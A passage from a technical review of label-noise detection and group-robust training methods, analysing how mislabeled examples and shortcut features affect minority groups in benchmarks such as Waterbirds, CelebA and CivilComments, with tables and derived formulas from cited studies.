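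Forgetting time is also fairly stable, with a correlation between runs of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning time. It still identified wrong labels with the Adam optimiser, even though the network then learned most correct and wrong labels at about the same time. But it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, the network can learn B without forgetting anything, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything.

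### Why horses against the sky are forgotten early

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10, without changing any labels. The first images it forgot included horses on blue backgrounds and airplanes on green ones. The researchers concluded that the network was using the background as a shortcut. These images have correct labels but conflict with that shortcut, and the network forgot them as early as it would forget mislabeled images.

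The sum over B's examples may explain why. The theory assumes that a rare example shares no features with the majority groups, but a horse against the sky shares its background with most of the airplanes in B. Because those airplanes have the opposite label, their terms are negative, just as they would be for an airplane mislabeled as a horse. The horses in B contribute positive terms, but the airplanes outweigh them if the network relies mainly on the background.

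The same could happen on Waterbirds. Half B would contain about 1,750 landbirds on land, from which the network would learn to associate land backgrounds with landbirds, making it more likely to misclassify a waterbird in a forest. Only about 530 waterbirds on water would counter this by teaching it what waterbirds look like. The outcome would depend on how much the network relies on the background and how much on the bird. The paper does not include this test, and its evidence from the horses and airplanes is a small gallery of images without counts, so it is unclear how many of the early-forgotten images had backgrounds that conflicted with their labels.

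Mislabeled examples can also escape detection. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, wrong labels within a rare group were forgotten roughly as slowly as correct ones, because B contained almost nothing to contradict them. Systematic errors should be even harder to find. If meadowlarks are consistently mislabeled, a random split puts some in both halves, and those in B would support the wrong labels in A.

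Maini and colleagues recommend looking at the images forgotten first to find which shortcut a model uses. This is sensible because a person can immediately tell a horse in front of the sky from a mislabeled airplane. Deleting those images automatically would remove the correctly labeled horse along with the mislabeled airplane.

### Detectors from 2025

Newer detectors are better at keeping correctly labeled examples that a network learns slowly. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) track how predicted probabilities change during training rather than how high they are. They trained a network on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human annotators' labeling mistakes, and examined images with a high loss. For correctly labeled dogs, the probability of "dog" was low but rose faster than that of any other class. For cats mislabeled as dogs,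 the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

Their method, confidence tracking, follows the gap between the given label and every other class c during training:

gap for class c at epoch t = p(given label, t) − p(c, t)

It accepts an example as correctly labeled if all the gaps show a statistically significant upward trend. It checks this with the Mann–Kendall test, which uses only the order of the values, so a few extreme ones have little effect. Pan and colleagues add the accepted examples to those that another method has already selected. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, the share of correctly labeled examples that were kept rose from 69.3% to 82.4% for a loss-based method and from 84.1% to 85.6% for the AUM. Precision stayed about the same.

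Confidence tracking assumes that correct labels dominate the early updates, since correctly labeled images of a class resemble each other and push the network in the same direction. A strong shortcut undermines this assumption. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues found that the loss on examples that conflict with the shortcut rose at first, so the network assigned less probability to their correct labels. Confidence tracking would probably reject these examples, at least until the network began to learn the core feature.

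Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, count the epochs in which the prediction differs from the given label:

wrong events = number of epochs t with f(x) ≠ y at epoch t

The number of epochs with an incorrect prediction never goes down, so it remains informative after the network has memorised the wrong labels and their loss has fallen to zero. It equals the total number of epochs minus the number with a correct prediction. Maini and colleagues had already tested the number of correct predictions in 2022, with an AUC of 0.900 on CIFAR-10.

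Zhang and colleagues add an interpretation of the whole distribution. Counts are low for clearly correct labels, high for clearly wrong ones, and in between for difficult examples, because their predictions keep switching between similar classes. For each class, the researchers fit two overlapping curves to the counts and use them to estimate how likely a label is to be wrong and how difficult the example is.

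This would probably not protect an image of a waterbird in a forest. A network that relies on the background consistently predicts "landbird" for such an image, so the image would get a high count and look like a clear labeling error. The second training stage could then make matters worse, because it replaces the labels of examples judged likely to be mislabeled with the network's own predictions, and here that prediction would be based on the shortcut.

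*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many of these scores under the same conditions. Each method flagged exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels it missed equals the share of its flags that fell on correct labels. The table gives this share for four scores. In the column headings, "random" noise spreads wrong labels evenly over the classes, "paired" noise relabels some examples from each class as one other class, and the last three datasets contain real mistakes.

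| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% random | CIFAR-100, 20% paired | CIFAR-10N, 9% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 7.1% | 22.2% | 23.9% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
| Cartography confidence | 7.6% | 41.4% | 25.2% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Wrong events | 7.6% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2% | 17.7% | 23.4% | 28.4% | 35.1% |

The last score, a new combination by Pickler and colleagues, first averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin. It was the most reliable overall, but the choice of score matters less than the kind of error. All four scores find random wrong labels easily, but when the errors are real mistakes, between a quarter and a third of the labels flagged by even the best score are correct.

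On CIFAR-10N with 9% noise, the best score would flag about 4,500 of the 50,000 training images, and about 1,050 of those have correct labels. These false alarms make up 2.1% of the data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds dataset, so a detector with the same error rate could flag every member of a group that small.

None of the three 2025 studies tested its detectors on data with a known shortcut. Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used standard label-noise benchmarks, and Pickler and colleagues added seven tabular datasets, including one on credit fraud. The closest test is still Ahn and Yun's from 2022, in which label-noise filters also deleted correctly labeled conflicting examples.

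The 2024 survey *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* calls for scores that do more than separate correct from mislabeled examples, since some hard examples represent a minority or counteract a bias in the training data. It proposes measuring how much each training example improves predictions on test examples from the minority group. This would address the problem directly, but it requires knowing which test examples belong to that group.

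## Outliers already present in real datasets

Ordinary datasets contain wrong labels and odd examples, which can disrupt methods that emphasise high losses even when nobody has added noise.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in two methods. CVaR DRO trains on the worst-fitted fraction α of the data, while χ²-DRO lets any example gain weight but limits the average squared distance of the weights from equal weighting. Both methods did worse than standard training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and their test accuracy jumped around between epochs. Training loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser was probably not at fault.

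### Deleting the hardest examples

To test whether outliers were the cause, the researchers trained a standard model on the 5,049 COMPAS training examples, deleted the 200 with the highest loss, and repeated this with a new model. After five rounds, they had deleted 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the data. On the remaining examples, both robust methods became stable and did better than standard training. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the robust methods became unstable and performed poorly again, while standard training's performance hardly dropped.

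The deletions show that the robust methods are sensitive to high-loss examples, but they don't establish that these examples are outliers. A model trained the standard way predicts only 69% of COMPAS test cases correctly, so many people do something other than what it predicts. A defendant with a long record who doesn't reoffend has a high loss even though the label is correct. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis, concedes that not all the deleted examples were outliers and offers the flipped labels as further evidence. The flipped labels show that wrong labels can cause the instability, but the instability in the original data could have another cause.

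### Ignoring the highest losses

The remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), ignores a share ε of the examples with the highest losses and applies the robust method to the rest. In a batch of n examples, CVaR-DORO drops the d = ⌊ε · n⌋ highest losses and then minimises

CVaR-DORO loss = average of the highest α · (n − d) remaining losses

On CelebA, tuning selected ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, with batches of 400 images. The method therefore ignores the two images with the highest loss in each batch and trains on about the next 80. It chooses again at every step, so an image ignored at one step can still be used for training later.

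Zhai and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy over 16 overlapping groups per dataset, so the figures below are not comparable with results for the usual four CelebA groups. They used validation group labels to choose the settings and the best epoch.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.9% | 95.0% | 64.6% | 92.0% |
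| CVaR DRO | 66.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% | 89.1% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 92.9% | 68.0% | 90.5% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.8% | 83.9% | 65.6% | 90.1% |
| χ²-DORO | 68.3% | 82.2% | 67.2% | 90.1% |

The researchers conclude that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy, but χ²-DORO has a lower average than χ²-DRO on CelebA. Of the worst-group gains in the table, only that of CVaR-DORO over CVaR DRO on CelebA has 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. With α fixed at 0.2, a little trimming raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 72.2%. Trimming also made training steadier. In a comparison with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points.

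CVaR-DORO lost its advantage over standard training when models were chosen without validation group labels. On CelebA, choosing the model with the highest average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.4% for CVaR-DORO and 45.8% for standard training. Choosing by the lowest CVaR or CVaR-DORO loss didn't help either. In 2025, Zhai still described choosing a model without group labels as an open problem and doubted whether the many robust methods of the past decade generalise better under distribution shift.

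### How trimming can remove the minority

A CelebA batch of 400 images contains 3.4 blond men on average, and CVaR-DORO discards two images from each batch. If blond men have the highest losses, it could discard more than half of them. χ²-DORO used ε = 0.01, so it discards 1% of the images, which is more than the blond men's 0.85% share of the data. On CivilComments, DORO discards one comment from each batch of 128, or 0.8%, while the smallest group (toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam) makes up 0.4% of the data.

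Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at ε = 0.005 and then fell, and they conjectured that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The peak could also be the point after which the benefit of trimming more noise no longer outweighs the harm of removing blond men along with it.

Their theory treats the training data as a mixture of clean data P and arbitrary outliers P̃:

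training data = (1 − ε) · P + ε · P̃

To keep a clean minority apart from the outliers, they assume that the loss on clean data has a bounded moment. In the simplest version, the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ² for every model under consideration. A clean group can then have a very high loss only if it is very small. Under this assumption, with α as the smallest group's share,

worst-group loss ≤ the larger of 3 · (CVaR-DORO loss) and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

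The assumption rules out little, as an invented example shows. A dataset has 1,000 images, of which 10 are correctly labeled minority images and 10 are mislabeled, and DORO ignores the 1% with the highest loss.

| Images | Loss in case A | Loss in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minority images, correct labels | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 mislabeled images | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 980 other images | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In case A, DORO ignores the mislabeled images and concentrates on the minority, as intended, but in case B it ignores the whole minority and concentrates on the mislabeled images. The clean images have the same losses in both cases, so the assumption holds equally well, with σ = 0.46 for this model. The second term of the bound is then 13.8, which is above the minority's loss of 4.6, so the bound holds but does not protect the minority.

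More generally, suppose a model fits everything except a minority of share α, on which its loss is L. Then σ is at least L · √α, and the second term is at least 3L · √(ε/α). The second term can be below L only if ε is less than about α/9. For blond men in CelebA, ε would have to be below 0.1%, a fifth of the value tuning selected.

Zhai and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the problem entirely. Their construction uses two models. With α = 0.1, for example, the first model fits 99% of the data perfectly and has a loss of 4.6 on the other 1%, while the second has a loss of 0.23 on everything. If the 1% is a real minority, the first model's CVaR loss is 0.46, compared with 0.23 for the second, so the second is better. If the 1% consists of outliers, the first model is better because its loss on clean data is 0. The training data are identical in both cases, so a learner needs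 other information to choose correctly.

### Removing outliers from the error set

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for that information in the network's features. They added a filter to Just Train Twice. Before upweighting the error set, they measured how far each example's features in the layer before the final scores lie from the average of its labeled class, and they dropped the errors that lie too far away. An example that the filter drops still counts once in the final training. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts deviations in directions where the class varies widely. With x for an example's features, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of its labeled class,

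M(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

The cut-off comes from a chi-squared distribution at a significance level of 0.001. But Chen and colleagues tuned the distribution's degrees of freedom to maximize worst-group accuracy on FEVER's validation set, so the 0.001 is not a real false-alarm rate. They reused the FEVER settings on MultiNLI.

The filter removed 2,077 examples (1.2% of the training data) from the FEVER error set and 1,821 (0.5%) from the MultiNLI error set. The worst groups were supported claims in FEVER and neutral pairs in MultiNLI that contained a negation word. Chen and colleagues counted more words as negation, including "only" and "failed", than earlier studies did.

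| Method | FEVER, worst group | FEVER, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.6% | 87.8% | 72.0% | 84.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5% | 86.8% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 50.2% | 87.4% | 77.3% | 83.0% |

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by a statistically significant 1.8 points. On FEVER, it didn't improve. The only FEVER group with a significant gain was refuted claims with a negation word, for which the shortcut gives the right answer.

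The filter removed the largest shares of errors from supported claims and entailments, and less than 1% of the errors from every other group. FEVER's worst group is therefore among those that lost the most. If the features encode the shortcut, a correctly labeled claim that conflicts with it can lie far from its class average, so the filter may have removed useful examples from that group.

On MultiNLI, the worst group lost few or no examples, so its gain must come from changes to other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that outliers in one class shift the boundaries between classes. A simpler possibility is that upweighting fewer entailments made the model predict entailment less often. Accuracy fell slightly in both entailment groups and rose in both neutral groups, although only the worst group's change was significant. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entailments from the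 error set would test this explanation.

The researchers also read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and one among the others. In one error, the label marks a claim that a song was released in 1968 as supported, although the evidence gives 1998. On MultiNLI, they found 10 errors among the outliers and 4 among the others. Most outliers in both samples had acceptable labels. If the MultiNLI rates hold across the whole dataset, the filter removed about 180 wrong labels from the error set and left about 15,600 in the training data.

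### Wrong and ambiguous labels in the benchmarks

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators label 1,000 CelebA images independently. They also compared the dataset's own labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people checked 100 images per attribute, half of them labeled positive.

| Check | Blond hair | Male |
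|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| CelebA labels contradict each other on duplicates | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| CelebA label differs from the three evaluators' judgement | 6% | 0% |

The first row measures ambiguity more than error, since careful people can disagree about whether hair is blond or light brown. The duplicates give a rough lower estimate of the error rate, because they don't reveal mistakes that both copies share. If mistakes on the two copies were independent, a contradiction rate of 2.2% would mean that about 1.1% of blond-hair labels are wrong, or about 1,800 training images. That is more than the 1,387 images of blond men.

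Images count as blond men only if they are labeled "male", so errors in the gender labels matter too. Wu and colleagues rejected 4.2% of the "male" labels they checked, but only 0.2% of the others. If 4.2% of all images labeled "male" show women, and these women are blond as often as other women, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. This estimate is probably too high, because duplicates rarely have conflicting gender labels, but even a low error rate can contaminate such a small group.

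These audits sampled from the whole dataset, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues counted the wrong or ambiguous labels in a complete error set. The CelebA error set in *Just Train Twice* has about 14,000 images. At a label error rate of 1.1%, wrong labels could make up at most 13% of that set. At the 6% rate from *MAAD-Face*, the limit would be about 70%, so the audits don't establish how much of the error set is mislabeled.

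The CivilComments error set is nearly identical to the toxic class, so it would include almost every harmless comment labeled "toxic" but few of the toxic comments labeled "non-toxic". Annotators' disagreements about what counts as toxic affect the error set in the same one-sided way.

The label errors in Waterbirds are easier to trace because they involve three whole species, the meadowlark, the wood pewee and the Eastern Towhee. Wang and colleagues list the Eastern Towhee under water but the Green-tailed Towhee under land.

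Waterbirds has about 24 training images for each of its 200 species. If these three species have the wrong label in the training set, about 72 images are mislabeled, or 6% of the waterbird class. Three or four of them would be among the 56 images labeled as waterbirds on land backgrounds. If Just Train Twice flagged the mislabeled images at the same rates as other images in their groups, they would make up about 12 of the 257 images in its error set, or 5%. If it flagged all 72, they would make up 28%. Matching the flagged images to their species would show how many are mislabeled.

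The imperfect background labels may matter too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* reports that group DRO did better on Waterbirds with groups inferred from image style than with the official groups, and suggests that the official labels are the reason.

Difficult images can also make poor training data even when the group proportions are right. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose a training subset, took the same number of Waterbirds images from each group in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with random images, 64.0% with easy ones and 52.2% with difficult ones. Wrong labels or correctly labeled birds that are hard to recognise could explain part of this difference.

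## What flipped labels do to error-set methods

The audits of CelebA and Waterbirds don't show how many wrong labels end up in an error set. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by flipping labels themselves. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) changed each training label in the two datasets to the other class with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%, then compared standard training with Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA).

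SSA, a 2022 method, uses more information than the other two. It trains a model on validation images with group labels to predict the shortcut, such as the background. It then applies that model to the training images and runs group DRO on the resulting groups.

For Just Train Twice, Oh and colleagues trained the identification model for 50 epochs on Waterbirds and one epoch on CelebA. They then added 50 copies of the error set to the training data, so λ is about 50. They took their settings from earlier work and list the same ones for every noise level. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

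| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% (96.9%) | 64.8% (94.5%) | 64.9% (91.3%) | 62.9% (89.3%) |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% (94.7%) | 71.0% (91.4%) | 72.6% (85.8%) | 66.0% (89.9%) |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% (86.5%) | 56.5% (67.0%) | 6.0% (13.5%) | 2.7% (10.7%) |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% (91.8%) | 87.2% (88.5%) | 80.3% (82.5%) | 74.7% (77.3%) |
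| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% (95.2%) | 47.7% (92.7%) | 48.0% (89.1%) | 48.5% (85.8%) |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% (87.1%) | 8.0% (21.7%) | 2.7% (8.9%) | 5.2% (23.6%) |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% (91.5%) | 74.8% (81.0%) | 24.5% (35.7%) | 15.1% (25.8%) |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% (90.6%) | 73.5% (81.1%) | 67.4% (76.7%) | 63.2% (72.9%) |

Flipped labels hardly change the results of standard training. Just Train Twice falls far below the 50% that guessing would average, and Learning from Failure does too, but only on CelebA. At 20% noise on CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice has a standard deviation of 36 points, so probably only some of the runs collapsed.

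A loss function that resists label noise does not by itself protect the minority group. When Oh and colleagues combined standard training with generalized cross-entropy on CelebA with 30% label noise, average accuracy was 92.0%, but worst-group accuracy was only 52.6%.

### How much of the error set is mislabeled

Suppose that the identification model follows the shortcut perfectly, that a share π of the training examples conflicts with the shortcut, and that the label noise rate is η in every group. With two classes, the model then misclassifies conflicting examples with correct labels, which make up π(1 − η) of the data, and aligned examples with wrong labels, which make up (1 − π)η. A conflicting example with a wrong label agrees with the shortcut and stays out of the error set. The precision for correctly labeled conflicting examples is therefore

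precision = π(1 − η) / [π(1 − η) + (1 − π)η]

With π = 5%, as on Waterbirds, the formula gives:

| Label noise rate | Conflicting, correct label (share of the data) | Aligned, wrong label (share of the data) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 0.95% | 84% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 17% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 11% |

Precision is one half when η = π, so the smaller the minority, the less noise it takes to fill half of the error set with wrong labels. CelebA's blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so for a group that size, a noise rate of 0.85% would be enough. The rough estimate from the duplicate faces is higher, with 1.1% of blond-hair labels wrong.

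Oh and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model with d features. Among the share θ of examples with the highest loss, the share with wrong labels is at least

min(1, η/θ) − C/√d

where C does not depend on d. At 10% noise, the 5% of examples with the highest loss would therefore consist almost entirely of wrong labels if d is large. But the theorem assumes that every feature is informative and that the features are independent within each class. Such a model recovers nearly every true label and makes few mistakes of its own. A model that relies on one shortcut also misclassifies real minority examples, so the theorem describes a strong identification model better than a weak one.

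Both results assume that noise affects all groups equally. Jo and colleagues also consider noise concentrated in minority groups, using a separate noise rate for each group. If only the conflicting examples have wrong labels, the second term in the denominator of the precision formula disappears and precision is 100%. The error set then contains no wrong labels to upweight, but it does not include the mislabeled examples, whose labels agree with the shortcut and keep reinforcing it. Under the same idealised assumptions, wrong labels in the majority are more dangerous for Just Train Twice because they enter the error set and are upweighted.

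### Why the final model learns the shortcut in reverse

Low precision alone would not explain an average accuracy of 10.7%. The clean Waterbirds error set already consisted mostly of aligned images, and upweighting them still helped; the difference is that those images had correct labels.

At 10% noise, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land have the label "waterbird". A model that follows the background predicts "landbird" for all 3,498, so the 350 are the only ones of these in the error set. With λ = 50, they count as about 17,500 examples, against about 3,150 with the correct label. The flips were random, so nothing in an image shows whether its label was flipped. Unless the final model memorises individual images, it fits the reweighted data best by predicting "waterbird" for all 3,498.

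In general, the wrong label outweighs the correct one among aligned examples when λη exceeds 1 − η, or

λ > (1 − η) / η

Among conflicting examples, the correctly labeled ones are in the error set and the mislabeled ones are not. The correct label has a weight of λ(1 − η) there and the wrong one only η, so upweighting makes the correct label more dominant than before. With λ = 50, the shares are:

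| Label noise rate | Inversion threshold for λ | Correct labels among aligned examples, after upweighting | Correct labels among conflicting examples, after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 15% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 4 | 7% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4% | 99.2% |

Nearly every bird on land, whatever its species, is now labeled a waterbird, and nearly every bird on water is labeled a landbird. The background is again an easy and reliable clue to the label, but the association is reversed. A final model that learned this reversed shortcut perfectly would misclassify all aligned images and correctly classify all conflicting ones.

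Average accuracy on Waterbirds conventionally weights each group by its share of the training set, so this model would score 5%. The observed averages are 13.5% at 20% noise and 10.7% at 30%. The final models must therefore have misclassified most of the aligned images, which are the majority. Their accuracy on those images was between 8.9% (if they got every conflicting image right) and 14.2% (if they got every one wrong) at 20% noise, and between 6.0% and 11.3% at 30%. If they learned the reversed shortcut, their worst group is an aligned one, whereas standard training usually does worst on waterbirds on land. Reversing every prediction of the model trained at 30% noise would give an average accuracy of 89.3%, the same as standard training.

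Oh and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group, so the table can't confirm that the conflicting images were classified correctly, but a small simulation in the same paper supports this. The training set had 1,000 majority points and five minority points in two dimensions, with random labels for 20% of them, and Just Train Twice added 30 copies of its error set. The final model learned a boundary that fit the minority but was wrong for the majority. Oh and colleagues attribute this to excessive focus on noisy labels, and the threshold explains why such focus reverses the predictions instead of just making them less accurate.

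### Where the prediction fails at 10% noise

A λ of 50 is also far above the threshold of 9 at 10% noise, yet Just Train Twice reached an average accuracy of 67.0% on Waterbirds and 81.0% on CelebA, so the idealised model is too pessimistic here.

One reason may be that a real identification model also misclassifies aligned examples with correct labels. If it flags a share s of these, and still flags all the mislabeled ones, inversion requires

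λη > (1 − η) · [1 + (λ − 1)s]

With λ = 50, preventing inversion takes a false-flag rate of at least 9% at 10% noise, 23% at 20% noise and 42% at 30% noise. False flags on correctly labeled majority examples therefore protect the majority, even though they lower precision. The rise in the required rate would fit a model that is damaged at 10% noise and collapses at 20%.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The error set that Liu and colleagues published for clean Waterbirds data contained 13% of the waterbirds on water but only 0.1% of the landbirds on land. At those rates, 10% noise would reverse the final model's predictions for landbirds on land but not for waterbirds on water. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the weighted average, so average accuracy could not exceed 27%. Noise may have made the identification model much less accurate on landbirds, or the model may have fitted many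 of the wrong labels, which would keep those examples out of the error set. Oh and colleagues also chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which could have favoured an epoch before the reversal was complete. Publishing the error sets under noise would help separate these explanations.

The collapse shows the effect of reusing a λ chosen on clean data when the labels are noisy. It does not rule out a gain from a smaller λ. At 10% noise, standard training, which is the same as λ = 1, did better on the worst group (64.8% against 56.5%), and anyone with a reliable validation set could have found this by searching over λ.

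### Why Learning from Failure and SSA react differently

Learning from Failure has no λ, but the ratio between two of its weights plays the same role. In the invented example of red zeros and green sevens, the mislabeled digit had more than 15 times the weight of a correctly labeled aligned one, which is above the threshold of 9 for two classes with 10% noise. An average accuracy of 8.9% on CelebA at 20% noise suggests the same reversal.

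Oh and colleagues don't explain why the method holds up on Waterbirds. They set q in generalized cross-entropy to 0.001 instead of 0.7, which makes it almost ordinary cross-entropy. Over up to 300 epochs, the biased model could memorise the wrong labels among only 4,795 images, and the weights of the mislabelled images would drop. Memorising about 16,000 wrong labels in CelebA within 50 epochs is harder. The stability on Waterbirds is also less impressive than it looks, because Learning from Failure beat standard training by only 2.3 points on clean labels.

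SSA declines steadily without collapsing, even though noise corrupts its groups. It infers the background correctly but combines it with the given label, which may be wrong. At 10% noise, the group labeled "waterbird on land" would contain about 50 real waterbirds and 350 landbirds. SSA is probably protected because group DRO weights groups, not individual examples. If all four groups ended up with equal total weight, the mislabeled landbirds on land would have at most one group's weight, while the correctly labeled ones would have almost all of another's. The correct label would then keep a slim majority of the weight on landbirds on land, 53% at 10% noise and 51% at 30%. Upweighting each flagged example by a fixed factor has no such limit, because the error set's total weight grows with the number of wrong labels.

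A clean set with group labels can offer stronger protection if it determines the weight of each example. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set weights by estimating how each training example affects the worst-group loss on such a set. When they flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out training data they reweighted, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and minority examples with wrong labels received weights close to zero. But the noise affected only the refitting of the last layer, because the network had learned its features from other images with clean labels.

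### More classes raise the threshold

With C classes, symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels over C − 1 alternatives. Any one wrong label then outweighs the correct one only if

λ > (C − 1)(1 − η) / η

In 2022, Ahn and Yun tested Just Train Twice on data with different numbers of classes. They measured accuracy on test data without the shortcut correlation, and tuned each method on validation data that was itself noisy and biased. The noise rates below give the share of labels that are actually wrong.

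| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Threshold for λ | Standard training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 10 | 9% | 91 | 39.2% | 63.2% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting | 10 | 45% | 11 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 10 | 9% | 91 | 25.4% | 23.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting | 10 | 45% | 11 | 31.9% | 24.5% |
| BAR | 6 | 8% | 55 | 54.4% | 55.7% |
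| BFFHQ | 2 | 5% | 19 | 71.4% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, Just Train Twice gained 24 points even though its error set held far more mislabeled digits than conflicting ones. A contaminated error set can thus be useful when the wrong labels are spread across too many classes for any one of them to compete with the correct label. With the same thresholds, Just Train Twice lost accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10, so avoiding inversion is not enough. Ahn and Yun also ran the method on Waterbirds with its published settings, and its worst-group accuracy fell below that of standard training as noise increased, in line with the results of Oh and colleagues.

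### Label noise also favours the shortcut

Wrong labels can hurt a minority group even without upweighting. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed a linear model with enough irrelevant features to memorise every training example. The model can fit the data by using either the core feature or the shortcut and memorising the exceptions to whichever it uses.

With n examples, of which a share γ is aligned, a model that uses the core feature has to memorise the nη wrong labels. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise every label that disagrees with it, which is n[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]. The difference is

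extra examples to memorise with the shortcut = n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

On Waterbirds, a model using the shortcut must memorise 240 more images than one using the core feature when labels are clean, 192 more at 10% noise and 96 more at 30%. Noise creates exceptions to both rules, but some of the wrong labels agree with the shortcut, so the core feature loses part of its advantage. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut solution has the smaller weights once its simplicity reduces them by more than the extra memorising increases them. With more data, the extra memorising increases the weights further, which favours the core feature.

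In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of cases. The model classified minority test examples almost perfectly when trained on clean labels. As label noise increased, its errors rose much faster on the minority than on the majority, and its decision boundary tilted towards the shortcut.

On real images, they weighted the four groups equally and otherwise used the ordinary loss. With 10% noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Group DRO fell to similar levels, 61.9% and 63.0%. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, standard training without balancing lost 3.9 and 1.0 points. The setups differ, but balancing may be more sensitive to noise because it also gives more weight to the few wrong labels within a small group.

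These drops don't prove that the theorem's mechanism operates in real networks. Qiao and Low found that methods which resist noise in simulations had no consistent advantage on real images. They suggest two possible reasons: pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and gender in CelebA may not be easier to learn than hair colour. Greater reliance on the shortcut also can't explain the collapse of Just Train Twice, because a model that relies on the background still classifies the majority correctly.

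### Upweighting high-loss measurements of drug binding

Oh and colleagues also tested data with natural noise, where the task is to predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Binding depends on both, but a model can take a shortcut by using only one of them. The measurements come from laboratory experiments whose conditions vary. One of the two datasets, Davis, has 30,056 values for 68 drugs and 442 proteins, and records every affinity below 5 as exactly 5.

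Just Train Twice works only for classification, so the researchers built a version for numerical predictions, which they called "hard". It trains a model, picks the 500 examples with the highest loss, and trains a second model with extra copies of them. Each group consists of all the pairs that share a particular drug or protein. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) over five splits of the Davis data, with standard deviations in brackets.

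| Method | All pairs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.268 (0.01) | 0.860 (0.14) |
| Upweighting the 500 highest losses | 0.299 (0.02) | 1.196 (0.24) |

Upweighting raised the overall error by 12% and the worst group's error by 39%. In the same paper, a method that selects examples by predictive entropy did slightly better than standard training.

Oh and colleagues blame noisy measurements for the failure of high-loss upweighting, which is plausible but untested, since they didn't check the 500 examples. Some could be accurate measurements of unusually strong binding that the model finds hard to predict. Squared error also gives large misses heavy weight, so a few extreme values could account for much of the increase in the worst group's error. Remeasuring the selected pairs would show how many of the original measurements were wrong.

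## Replacing loss with predictive entropy

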